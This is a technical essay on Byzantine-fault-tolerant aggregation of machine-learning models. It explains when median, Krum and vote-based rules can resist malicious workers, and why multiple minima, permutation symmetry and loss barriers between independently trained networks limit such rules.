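$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\alpha + \frac{d\log m}{\sqrt m} + \sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}}\right)$$

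For a fixed number of parameters d and few attackers, this rate is only a logarithmic factor slower than averaging the honest models. But the middle term is small only if each worker has far more than d² examples, which for the digit classifier means more than 60 million.

The median also wastes some honest data. Wang and colleagues put its efficiency at 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 honest workers is about as precise as the average of 64. They correct the median by counting how many workers' values fall below each of several points around it and comparing those counts with the ones expected from a bell curve. Using five points raises the efficiency to 91%, and using more can raise it to at most 95.5%. The proof for this version requires the fraction of Byzantine workers to shrink as the data grow, while the plain median can withstand nearly half the workers being Byzantine.

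### When a unique minimum or convexity is not enough

A unique minimiser alone doesn't keep honest models close. Let the loss on an example be w⁴ − zw, where z is a random number that averages zero over the source. The loss over the whole source is then w⁴, which has its only minimum at 0. A worker whose examples average z = 0.004 minimises w⁴ − 0.004w, whose slope, 4w³ − 0.004, is zero at w = 0.1. If w²/2 replaced w⁴, the worker's minimiser would be only 0.004.

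The curve w⁴ has a unique minimum but is so flat there that it isn't strongly convex. Halving the distance between the honest models and the true minimiser takes about 64 times as many examples for w⁴, compared with four times as many for w²/2.

In this example the wide spread does little harm, because the loss at 0.1 is only 0.0001. With one parameter and a convex loss, the median of several minimisers is also a minimiser, but with more parameters it may not be. The loss (x + y + z − 1)² is convex, and it is zero everywhere on the plane x + y + z = 1. Three honest workers with this loss can send the models from the earlier example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All three have zero loss, but their median, (0, 0, 0), has loss 1. Their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), lies on the plane and so has zero loss.

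Penalising large parameters makes the minimiser unique in this case. With 0.05(x² + y² + z²) added to the loss, all three entries of the minimiser are about 0.328, where the original loss is about 0.0003. Along the plane, however, all the curvature comes from the penalty, so μ is 0.1 and any tilt in those directions moves a worker's minimiser by ten times the size of the tilt. A weaker penalty changes the solution less but leaves the honest workers' models further apart.

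Convexity isn't necessary either. The tilted W-shaped curve (x² − 1)² + 0.2x is non-convex, but its left valley is about 0.4 deeper than its right one. If each honest worker's loss stays within 0.1 of this curve everywhere, each loss must still have its lowest point in the left valley. The curve bends sharply there, which keeps the workers' minimisers close together. Minsker and Strawn's guarantee for maximum-likelihood estimates, which choose the parameters that make the data most probable, also doesn't assume convexity. It requires that estimates rarely land far from the true value.

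Every honest worker must find that lowest point, which is difficult. Gradient descent from 2 with small steps stops in the right-hand valley. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that minimising a non-convex loss may be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

### What a single round costs without attackers

Some of the median's limits remain even when all workers are honest. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, studied the plain average of local minimisers in that setting. Its typical error is of order 1/√(nm) + 1/m, so it matches training on all the data in one place if n, the number of workers, is at most m, the number of examples per worker. The 1/m term is a bias that all workers share, so averaging doesn't remove it. Each worker can reduce the bias to order 1/m^1.5 by fitting a second model to a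 random part of its data, estimating the bias from the difference between the two models, and subtracting it.

These results need a loss whose curvature doesn't change abruptly near w\*. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the loss curves twice as sharply to the left of its minimum at 0 as to the right. A sample that pulls the minimiser to the right therefore moves it about twice as far as an equally unusual sample that pulls it to the left. The average of the local minimisers ends up too far right by an amount of order 1/√m, however many workers there are. The median does better in this case, because about half the honest minimisers still fall on each side of 0.

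Weak curvature is a more common problem. The constants in Zhang and colleagues' bound grow rapidly as μ falls, and Shamir, Srebro and Zhang (2013), in *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, prove that a small μ can hurt averaging itself, not just the bound. Suppose n workers hold m examples each. For any μ below 1/(9√m), they construct a strongly convex problem with one parameter on which averaging the workers' models does no better, up to a constant, than using one worker's data, however many workers there are. Training on the pooled data would reduce the squared error by a factor of n. With 10,000 examples per worker, the threshold is about 0.0011. Shamir and colleagues note that when the curvature comes from a penalty, designers usually make μ smaller as the data grow, often to 1/√(nm) or less, which is below the threshold once there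 are more than 81 workers.

When local datasets are very small, both the average and the median of the local minimisers can be wrong. *One-Shot Federated Learning* (Salehkaleybar, Sharifnassab and Golestani, 2019) gives an example in which each worker holds one data point, which is equally likely to be either of two types. On the interval from 0 to 1, the loss for one type is lowest at 0 and the loss for the other is lowest at 1. The expected loss is lowest at 0.436. As the number of workers grows, the average approaches 0.5. The median of an odd number of workers is always 0 or 1, which is even farther from 0.436.

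The workers could send something more informative than their minimisers. Salehkaleybar and colleagues design messages from which the server reconstructs the gradient of the loss in a region around the likely minimiser, and the error of this method goes to zero as workers join, even with one example each. They also prove a limit for convex losses whose curvature may change abruptly. If each worker sends B bits, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

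$$\max\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m\,(nB)^{1/d}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. With ten parameters, a million workers and 1,000 bits per message, (nB)^(1/d) is only about 8. Pooling the data would divide a single worker's error by about 1,000.

### Exact recovery when the workers' losses differ

In all these results, the honest losses differ only because of sampling. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, let every worker have a different loss and ask when a server can find an exact minimiser of the honest workers' total loss. The server may examine each worker's entire loss function, as the worker reports it, instead of only a finished model. The answer is a condition called *2f-redundancy*. For every two groups S₁ and S₂ of n − 2f workers,

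$$\bigcap_{i\in S_1}\arg\min F_i \;=\; \bigcap_{i\in S_2}\arg\min F_i \;\neq\; \varnothing$$

where arg min F_i is the set of minimisers of F_i. In other words, any n − 2f workers have at least one minimiser in common, and every group of that size has the same ones. For convex, differentiable losses, Gupta and Vaidya prove that exact recovery is possible if and only if this holds.

Suppose four workers want to find two unknown numbers, a and b, whose true values are 1 and 2. Each worker has one correct equation: a = 1, b = 2, a + b = 3 or a − b = −1. A worker's loss is the squared error in its equation, so its minimisers form a line. At most one worker is Byzantine, so n − 2f = 2. Any two of the lines cross only at (1, 2), so the condition holds. If the third worker falsely reports a + b = 4, the other three lines still meet at (1, 2). No other three lines meet at one point, so the server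 can identify the right answer.

Without the fourth worker, n − 2f is 1 and the condition fails, because the lines differ. The lines a = 1, b = 2 and a + b = 4 cross in pairs at (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Any one of the three workers could be the liar, so the server can't tell which crossing is correct.

The general proof that the condition is necessary uses the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose n − 2f honest workers share a minimiser w† that doesn't minimise the honest workers' total loss. The f Byzantine workers can report losses whose only minimum is at w†. The server then receives n − f losses with a minimum at w† and f others. If those f others had come from the Byzantine workers instead, w† would be the only correct answer. The server can't distinguish the two cases, so any method that is correct in the second must also return w† in the first, where it is wrong.

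To prove that the condition is sufficient, Gupta and Vaidya let the server search for a point and a group of n − f workers such that the point minimises the total loss of every n − 2f workers within the group. The honest workers guarantee that such a group exists. Any group of n − f includes at least n − 2f honest workers, so the point the server finds minimises their total loss and, by redundancy, the total loss over all honest workers. This half of the proof doesn't need convexity. The search is impractical when there are many workers, as is the search for the most compact group, but Gupta and Vaidya also describe a faster gradient method for losses with additional properties.

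The same counting applies to error-correcting codes. A code can correct f wrong symbols only if every two codewords differ in at least 2f + 1 places, and in some codes any n − 2f correct symbols determine the message.

If each honest loss has a unique minimiser, 2f-redundancy implies that they all share the same one. An exact-match vote over finished models would then be enough, provided the workers compute that point exactly. In the example with four equations, a vote could fail because each worker could send any point on its line. The server succeeds there because it has the equations.

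Because real data are noisy, the honest workers' minimisers rarely coincide exactly. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) relaxes the goal to finding a point near the true minimiser. Its condition, (2f, ε)-redundancy, requires that removing up to f workers from any group of n − f moves the minimiser of the group's total loss by at most ε. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to get close to a true minimiser, where ε measures how close. When workers have strongly convex losses and sample from the same source, the curvature argument gives ε of order 1/(μ√m), so the data are approximately redundant without deliberate copying.

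When even approximate redundancy fails, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee for non-negative losses. The server finds the group of n − f workers with the lowest achievable total loss and returns the point that minimises it. At that point, the total loss of all but at most f of the honest workers is no higher than the lowest total achievable for all the honest workers.

Suppose three honest workers have losses w², w² and (w − 10)², and one Byzantine worker reports w². The server returns 0. Two honest workers have zero loss there, well below the lowest total loss the three honest workers can reach, which is about 67. The guarantee therefore holds, but the third honest worker has a loss of 100. The guarantee also covers non-convex losses if the server can find the lowest point of every group's total loss.

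## Why several minima defeat the vote

When a loss has several minima, honest workers can follow the protocol exactly and still finish far apart. The argument against the vote has three premises:

1. Honest workers may reach different minima.
2. The server cannot tell which minimum an honest worker should have reached, because that depends on the worker's own data, starting point and random choices.
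3. A Byzantine worker can send a model that an honest worker might have sent.

If all three hold and the honest workers are spread over enough minima, no rule that uses only the models can always return one that an honest worker sent.

A Byzantine worker can easily produce a plausible model by training exactly as the protocol requires, but from a starting point or on data chosen to suit its purpose. Further questions don't expose it, because it can answer as an honest worker with that data would. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of attacker in a proof about Byzantine agreement, in which a group of machines must settle on one value by exchanging messages. If the faulty machines follow the protocol with inputs of their own choice, the honest machines receive the same messages as they would if every machine were honest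 and had those inputs, so they must reach the same decision in both cases.

### The median at the top of the hump

Suppose four honest workers train on the W-shaped loss F(w) = (w² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. Two start left of 0 and send −1, and two start right of 0 and send 1. A single Byzantine worker sends 0. In order, the messages are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, so the median is 0. Every honest model has zero loss, but the median is at the local maximum between the two minima, where the loss is 1.

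The median lies within the honest range, from −1 to 1, but that range includes the hump. Any number the Byzantine worker sends within the range becomes the median, so the worker can pick the hump or any other point between −1 and 1.

The four honest workers often split evenly between the two valleys. If each is equally likely to start on either side, they split two and two in three cases out of eight. With 101 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the attackers control the median whenever between 41 and 50 of the 91 honest workers finish in the left valley, which happens about 70% of the time. More data per worker makes the honest models cluster more tightly on a strongly convex loss, but it does not bring two valleys closer together.

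Krum, which selects the message with the closest neighbours, can also end up on the hump. Suppose three of nine workers are Byzantine, which satisfies Krum's condition n > 2f + 2. The honest workers send −1.01, −1.00, −0.99, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, and the Byzantine workers all send 0. A message's score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. For a message of 0, these are the other two zeros and the honest models at −0.99 and 0.99, so the score is 1.9602. The lowest honest score, for the models at −0.99 and 0.99, is 1.9607. Krum selects 0 because the Byzantine messages are identical, while the honest models in each valley differ slightly.

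Constantinescu and colleagues distinguish measurements from votes, which helps to explain these failures. If several machines measure a room's temperature, any value within the range of the honest readings is a sensible answer, but if they vote for numbered candidates, a value between two votes is meaningless. Local models behave like temperature readings when the loss has a unique, sharply curved minimum. When the loss has several minima, models near different minima behave more like votes.

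### Five models and no safe choice

An exact-match vote avoids the hump in the example with five workers. The models −1 and 1 get two votes each, and 0 gets one. Since only one worker is Byzantine, any model with two votes must have come from at least one honest worker.

Now let two of the five workers be Byzantine. The server receives the models A, A, B, B and C, and honest training could have produced any of them. Whichever model the server returns, there is a case in which only Byzantine workers sent it:

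| Model returned | Workers that may be Byzantine | Models the honest workers sent in that case |
|---|---|---|
| A | the two that sent A | B, B, C |
| B | the two that sent B | A, A, C |
| C | the one that sent C | A, A, B, B |

If the server returns anything else, such as an average, it returns a model that no worker sent. The server receives the same five messages in all three cases, so a rule that depends only on the messages gives the same answer in all of them and is wrong in at least one. Trusting some workers more than others doesn't help, since any two of the five may be Byzantine. A rule that chooses at random is still wrong at least a third of the time in one of the cases, because for at least one of the three models, it returns either that model or something no worker sent at least that often.

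This argument depends on the server not knowing the minima. If the server knew that honest training could never produce C, it could conclude that the worker that sent C was Byzantine. At most one of the other four workers could then be Byzantine, so A and B would each have at least one honest sender, and the server could safely return either.

### How many workers would be enough

A model that f + 1 workers sent must have at least one honest sender. Whether any model gets that many votes depends on how widely the honest workers scatter. Suppose their models fall on at most k different minima, and that workers in the same valley send identical models. There are at least n − f honest workers, so the most popular minimum has at least (n − f)/k of them. This is more than f exactly when

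$$n > (k+1)f$$

If this condition holds, the server can safely return any model with more than f votes. If it fails, the n workers can form at most k + 1 groups of no more than f workers each, with each group sending a different model. Any one of the groups could be entirely Byzantine, while the remaining workers are honest and occupy at most k minima. Whatever the server returns may therefore be a model that no honest worker sent, by the same argument as for A, B and C. The condition is thus sufficient for a simple count of votes to work and necessary for any rule to work.

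When k = 1, this is the usual requirement that n exceed 2f. The number of Byzantine workers the vote can tolerate out of 100 falls quickly as k grows.

| Minima the honest workers may occupy | Largest tolerable f with 100 workers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 |

In the last row, every honest worker sends a different model. Each model then has only one sender, so a single Byzantine worker is enough to cast doubt on all of them.

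These figures assume the worst case, in which the honest workers are divided almost evenly among the minima. An uneven spread is much better for the server, which only needs more than f honest workers to reach the same minimum. If 90% of the honest workers do so, they outnumber the attackers as long as fewer than 47% of all workers are Byzantine, no matter how many other minima the loss has. The share of training runs that end in the most common minimum is therefore a better guide to whether a vote will work than the number of minima.

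Workers in the same valley usually send slightly different models, but the argument still holds if the differences are small. Suppose every honest model lies within a distance r of one of the k minima, and the server knows r. The server can then look for a message with at least f others within 2r of it. When n > (k + 1)f, some minimum has at least f + 1 honest models around it, so such a message exists. At least one of the f + 1 messages in the group is honest, so the chosen message lies within 2r of an honest model. For 100 workers, the server compares only 4,950 pairs of models, which is far quicker than searching for the most compact group. The method is useful only if r is much smaller than the distance between valleys. Otherwise, a model within 2r of an honest one could again be at the top of the hump.

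### The same limit in distributed computing

Researchers in distributed computing studied this problem long before voting was applied to neural networks. *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) examines *strong consensus*, in which machines must agree on a value that is the input of a correctly working machine, and the value can be more than a single bit. The number of correct machines needed depends on the number of possible values. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) states Neiger's limit as a formula. In the notation used here, no method works when n ≤ mf, where m is the number of possible values.

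The reasoning is similar. If n ≤ mf, the machines can split into m groups of at most f, each with a different value, and any group may be the faulty one. But strong consensus assumes that every machine has a list of the m possible values, so the others can identify a faulty machine that sends anything else. A server that receives trained models has no such list. The Byzantine workers can invent a minimum that no honest worker reached, which is why the bound for models has k + 1 where Neiger's has m. If the server had a list of the W-shaped loss's only minima, −1 and 1, it would need only n > 2f.

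The two problems also differ because strong consensus has no trusted server to count the votes. Each machine has to decide from the messages it receives, and a faulty machine can send different messages to different machines. In *Voting in the presence of byzantine faults*, Tseng notes that most voting systems assume a correct central collector, and proves further impossibility results for systems without one. The limit n > (k + 1)f applies even with a reliable server that receives every message unchanged.

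If nothing restricts which models honest machines may produce, m is the number of all possible models. With a billion 16-bit parameters, there are 2 to the power of 16 billion possible models. Constantinescu and colleagues note that strong consensus is impossible once the number of possible values grows faster than the number of participants. By Neiger's formula, strong consensus cannot tolerate even one faulty machine when m is at least n.

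Some papers use "strong consensus" for an easier problem. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023), for example, uses it to mean only that if all the honest machines propose the same value, they must decide on that value. This corresponds to the case k = 1 and requires n > 2f.

Splitting a large value into small pieces doesn't avoid the limit. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes how machines can agree on a long value one bit at a time, and notes that the result may be a value that no honest machine started with. For example, if three honest machines have 011, 101 and 110, a majority vote on each bit gives 111. The coordinate-wise median can likewise produce a model that no honest machine trained, because it chooses each parameter separately.

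The server can avoid returning a false model if it is allowed to return nothing. Constantinescu and colleagues describe a form of agreement in which the honest machines settle on either an honest input or a special symbol for "no answer". Applied to models, this means the server returns a model only if it has more than f votes. If the server receives A, A, B, B and C with f = 2, it returns nothing and can order a new round of training from new starting points. On the W-shaped curve, three honest workers with random starts all finish in the same valley one time in four. If the Byzantine workers never submit a model that matches an honest one, the server would need four full rounds of training on average. With more honest workers or more minima, the wait can be much longer.

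### What the server needs is a good model

The server ultimately needs a model that works, although the aim so far has been to return one that an honest worker sent. If A, B and C are equally good minima, it doesn't matter if only Byzantine workers sent the winner. On the W-shaped curve, a Byzantine worker that sends −1 does no harm. A Byzantine worker that sends a model honest training could have produced may do no more damage than an honest worker with an unlucky starting point.

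Work on gradients usually defines success without reference to which worker sent which gradient. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) requires an algorithm to find a point where the gradient of the honest workers' average loss is close to zero. This is a weak requirement for non-convex losses, because a server that returned the top of the hump would satisfy it. If training continued step by step, noise in the gradients would probably push the parameters off the hump and into one of the valleys, but a server that combines finished models only once takes no further steps, so the parameters would stay on the hump.

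The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, a gradient aggregation system, point out that a wrong direction from a mildly faulty worker may even help training by moving it out of a poor local minimum. But this depends on luck, and an attacker with enough computing power to study the loss can look for a harmful direction instead.

A plausible false model can be worse than an unlucky honest one if the attackers coordinate, if the winning model has a hidden flaw, or if the rule combines several good models into a bad one, as the median did.

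Coordination matters because attackers can all vote for the worst model that any honest worker reached. On the tilted W-shaped curve, the left valley is deeper than the right. If four of seven honest workers reach the left valley and three reach the right, three Byzantine workers can join the minority and make the shallower valley win by six votes to four. The server then returns an honest worker's model, but one that would have lost the vote without the attackers.

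The effect is larger when there are many minima. Suppose 90 honest workers are spread evenly over 30 minima, three in each. A server that picked an honest worker's model at random would return the worst minimum one time in 30. Ten Byzantine workers can give that minimum 13 votes against three for each of the others, so it wins every time. It also passes the test of having more than f votes. The fact that a model came from an honest worker therefore guarantees little about its quality when honest models vary widely.

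Xu and colleagues study a stricter goal, in which the winner must be the option with the most honest votes. In their example, seven honest machines vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and three Byzantine machines all vote for 1, which then beats 0 by five votes to three. If the machines pick the option with the most votes overall, the honest favourite is sure to win only if it leads the honest runner-up by more than f votes. With ten machines and f = 3, an honest split of five, one and one is safe, but a split of five and two is not, because the attackers can force a tie.

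Knowing from the votes that the honest favourite has won requires an even larger honest lead. The visible lead must exceed f, which Xu and colleagues show is guaranteed only when the honest lead exceeds 2f. With ten nodes and f = 3, all seven honest nodes would have to agree.

Even if the server always identified the model with the most votes from honest participants, that model might not be the best one. The number of votes a minimum gets depends on how many training runs end in it, and more runs can end in a wide, shallow minimum than in a narrow, deep one.

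El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that an attacker can craft a model with a low loss on the honest nodes' incomplete data and a high loss elsewhere. Even if honest training almost never produces such a model, a server that receives only parameters can't recognise it. The impossibility argument therefore still applies, because it requires only that the server be unable to rule the model out. With trusted test data, the server could easily reject a model at the top of the hump, but not necessarily one whose flaw appears only on unusual inputs.

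### Starting everyone from the same point

The impossibility depends on honest workers reaching different minima, and the server may be able to prevent that by giving them all the same starting point. Suppose worker i's data tilt the W-shaped loss slightly, so that it minimises

$$F_i(w) = (w^2-1)^2 + c_i w$$

where c_i is a small number that differs between workers. If every honest worker starts from 2 and takes small steps, they all finish near 1. Only a tilt greater than about 1.54 would remove the right-hand valley and let a worker slide through to the left. The second derivative of the loss at 1 is 8, so a tilt of 0.05 moves the bottom of the valley by only about 0.006. The honest models form a tight cluster, k is 1 again, and the median works for any f below n/2, although the loss is non-convex. Byzantine workers can still send −1, but the honest majority outvotes them.

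The result depends on the starting point. Suppose every worker starts from 0.01, close to the top of the hump. For a worker with c_i = 0.05, the top is at about 0.0125, so the worker starts just to the left of it and slides down to −1. For a worker with c_i = −0.05, the top is at about −0.0125, so the worker slides down to 1. A tiny difference in data therefore sends two honest workers from the same starting point to opposite valleys. The random choice of examples at each step can have the same effect, even when the workers' full datasets are very similar.

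A server that knows the starting point can also bound how far honest models move from it. If no gradient is longer than G, each step moves the parameters by at most γG, so after T steps an honest model lies within γGT of the start. The server can reject any model farther away. This works well for a few steps but not for a complete training run. With γ = 0.01, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the limit is 100, while the two valleys of the W-shaped curve are only 2 apart.

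*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) uses both ideas in a system called LiuBei. All machines generate the same initial model from a shared random seed, and workers discard any model that has moved implausibly far since the previous step. The paper reports that the shared seed is crucial for high accuracy. But LiuBei's servers also combine the workers' gradients at every step and regularly bring their own models back together, so the honest machines have little time to drift toward different minima. Workers that send only finished models get no such corrections once training starts.

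## Whether separately trained neural networks can be compared

The two minima of the W-shaped curve are two different models. A neural network's loss has far more minima, but many of them are the same network with its parameters in a different order. If the honest models differed only in this order, the server could reorder them to match before combining them.

### The same network in a different order

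A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each hidden unit multiplies the values it receives by its incoming weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer then multiplies the result by the unit's outgoing weights. If two units in a layer swap places and take their weights with them, the parameter vector changes but the network's output doesn't. This property is called *permutation symmetry*. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write a reordering of layer ℓ as

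$$W'_\ell = P\,W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P\,b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

where W holds a layer's weights, b its biases, and P is a matrix that only reorders entries. A layer with h hidden units has h! possible orders, and the counts for different layers multiply. Even a small network with three hidden layers of 512 units has roughly 10³⁵⁰⁰ equivalent parameter vectors. The random starting point largely decides which one a worker ends up with.

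A network with two hidden units is enough to defeat the median. Let it compute

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2x)$$

and suppose the workers have to learn the absolute value |x|. With the parameters listed as (u₁, u₂, v₁, v₂), one honest worker sends (1, −1, 1, 1) and another sends (−1, 1, 1, 1). Both networks compute |x| exactly. A Byzantine worker sends (0, 0, 1, 1), which is then also the coordinate-wise median, and that network outputs 0 for every x. The plain average of the two honest models is the same useless network, so averaging would fail even without an attacker. If the server first swaps the second worker's units, the two honest models become identical and outvote the third.

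With realistic layer widths and random initialization, almost every honest worker would end up with its neurons in a different order. A vote on the raw parameters then couldn't tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Reordering the neurons would solve this only if independently trained networks are nearly identical apart from that order.

### Measuring the hump between two models

Researchers test this by moving in a straight line from one model to the other and recording how far the loss rises on the way. The *loss barrier* between w and w′ is

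$$B(w,w') = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[F\big((1-\lambda)w+\lambda w'\big)-(1-\lambda)F(w)-\lambda F(w')\Big]$$

For the models −1 and 1 on the W-shaped curve, the barrier is 1, the height of the hump. Two models are *linearly mode connected* if the barrier between them is close to zero. Many experiments measure the barrier using the error rate instead of the loss.

A zero barrier means that the average of two models is about as good as the models themselves, but a median of models can still be worse. In the earlier example with the convex loss (x + y + z − 1)², no two honest models have a barrier between them, yet their median has loss 1. Models with no barrier between them can also be far apart, and the guarantees for Krum and similar rules depend on distance. The barrier experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about voting.

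### Runs that share their early training

The simplest way to keep honest models comparable is to give every worker the same starting point. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how well this works for image classifiers. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each on the same data in a different random order. They measured the error along the line between the finished copies, and treated a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. ImageNet, in the table, is a large set of photographs.

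| Network and dataset | Highest error between copies split at the start | Shared training needed to remove the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | less than 1 point above the copies' own error | none |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | random guessing | 1.5% of the run |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | random guessing | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | random guessing | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | random guessing | 20% |

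A shared random start thus kept two copies in the same valley only for the smallest task. For the other networks, a different order of examples was enough to send the copies into different valleys. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with full-length training after the split. The barriers were the same, so they depended on the network's state at the split rather than the number of remaining steps.

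A server could use this result by giving workers a partly trained model instead of a random one. An honest party would have to do the early training, but for these networks that is a small part of the total. The experiment was easier than most real cases, though, because both copies trained on the same examples. Workers with different data might need a longer period of shared training.

### Are independent runs copies of each other?

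Workers that start from different random points share no training. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) measured the barriers between such networks as increases in training error, before any reordering of the networks' units. Their datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
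|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,024 units | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Two convolutional layers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The average of two deep networks is about as accurate as random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time with ten equally common classes. Barriers grew quickly with depth. In the shallow networks, they rose and then fell as the layers became wider.

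Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these barriers come almost entirely from the order of the units. They proposed that most of the solutions SGD finds for sufficiently wide networks would lie in a single valley if the units were reordered correctly. They couldn't check every order, so they compared a set of independently trained networks with a set of randomly shuffled copies of one trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers in the two sets were very similar.

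The similarity of the barriers suggests that the conjecture is true, but doesn't establish it. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the barriers would also look alike if there were several truly different kinds of solution, with barriers both within and between them. A direct test has to find the right order of neurons and show that the barrier disappears. Entezari and colleagues' search did this for some shallow networks on easy datasets, but not for deep networks.

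### Aligning the units

Git Re-Basin finds the order much faster. Its main method, weight matching, needs no training data. It pairs each unit of model B with the unit of model A whose weights are most similar, then reorders B to match. Changing the order of one layer affects the best order for its neighbours, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until nothing improves. Finding the best overall order is NP-hard, but this approximation took 3 seconds for a small network and 33 seconds for a ResNet-50.

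After alignment, the barrier vanished on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it vanished for ResNets with much wider layers than usual, the first such result for two independently trained ResNets, but a barrier remained at normal width. On ImageNet, the barrier between two ResNet-50s fell by 67%, and the merged network was 51% accurate, while a single ResNet-50 normally reaches about 76%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also list outright failures, including with networks early in training, networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate, and ConvNeXt, a modern design with few permutation symmetries. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after reordering, and suggests that SGD with a high learning rate finds solutions that really do differ. A failed search doesn't prove that no good order exists, but this makes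 little difference for the server, since it can't use an order it can't find.

Voting also involves more than two models. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes the claim that any two networks can be matched to each other from the stronger claim that each network has a single ordering of its neurons that matches all the others at once. A median needs the stronger claim to hold. The paper finds that earlier experiments support only the weaker claim, and adds some evidence for the stronger one by showing that barriers among three networks shrink as the layers get wider.

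Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have further symmetries. An attention score, which sets how strongly a model weighs one word against another, depends on the product of query weights and key weights, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every score unchanged. A transformer therefore has infinitely many equivalent parameter vectors, and reordering produces only some of them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also allows rotations and other transformations that leave the network's outputs unchanged. It reports the first low- and zero-barrier paths between independently trained image transformers, and between independently trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards. One of its methods learns the alignment by training on task data, which a server may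 not have.

### Aligning models when some are malicious

All these experiments aligned models from ordinary training, and the conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD is likely to find, but a Byzantine worker can construct its parameters arbitrarily. In an example from Ainsworth and colleagues, a network has to detect which points in a square lie in the upper left quarter. Network A checks the vertical position in its first layer and the horizontal position in its second, while network B does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but no reordering removes the barrier between them. Averaging them without reordering produces a network that outputs "no" for every point.

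Rescaling gives a simpler example. The network (1000, −1000, 0.001, 0.001) computes |x|, just as (1, −1, 1, 1) does, and its units are in the same order. Averaging their parameters gives a network that computes about 250|x|, even though a server that tested each model separately would find nothing wrong with either.

The vote can tolerate such models because only the honest ones need to be aligned. If two honest workers send (1, −1, 1, 1) after alignment, the rescaled network does not change the median. The greater danger is that a Byzantine model disturbs the alignment of the honest ones. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for merging many models repeatedly matches each one to the average of the others, and a single malicious worker can control an average. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) finds a weakness in this step even when all workers are honest, since the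 average of unaligned networks may not lie in any valley. It proposes merging models in pairs and then merging the results, but a false model merged in the first round contaminates every later round.

It is safer to align every submission to a reference model that the server trained itself. The order of an honest model's neurons then depends only on that model and the reference, so Byzantine workers cannot influence it.

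Without a reference, the server can still select one of the submitted models. It aligns every pair, measures the remaining distances, and picks the model whose n − f closest models, counting itself, lie within the smallest radius. Let D now be the largest distance between two honest models after alignment. When f is below n/2, the selected model lies within D of an honest model, up to reordering, for the same reason as in the search for the most compact group. This method needs only pairwise alignment, the weaker kind. For 100 ResNet-50s, it would take 4,950 alignments, or about 45 hours at 33 seconds each. The guarantee is useful only if D is small, which a low barrier doesn't ensure.

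### Fine-tuning from one pretrained model

Many developers avoid the alignment problem by starting from an already trained model. *Fine-tuning* trains that model further on a new task, usually for a short time and with small steps. All the fine-tuned versions therefore share a long early phase of training, which is what removed the barriers in Frankle and colleagues' experiments.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) took CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. Averaging the weights of all 72 models, which they call a uniform soup, gave 79.97% accuracy, compared with 80.38% for the best single model and 79.89% for the second best. Averages of independently trained deep networks do no better than guessing, so this is strong evidence that most of the 72 were in the same loss valley.

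High learning rates can still move a model into another valley. Wortsman and colleagues therefore also made a "greedy soup", which starts with the best model and adds another only if accuracy on held-out data doesn't fall. It reached 81.03% accuracy. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) explains that averaging works here because, at each layer, the averaged network's output is nearly the average of the original networks' outputs.

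For voting, honest workers who fine-tune the same model on similar data therefore effectively form one cluster. The limit on Byzantine workers then returns to f < n/2, even though the loss is non-convex.

If the workers learn different things, a median may discard everything they learned. For example, if three workers each change a different parameter, the median leaves every parameter at its pretrained value, which is safe but undoes the workers' training.

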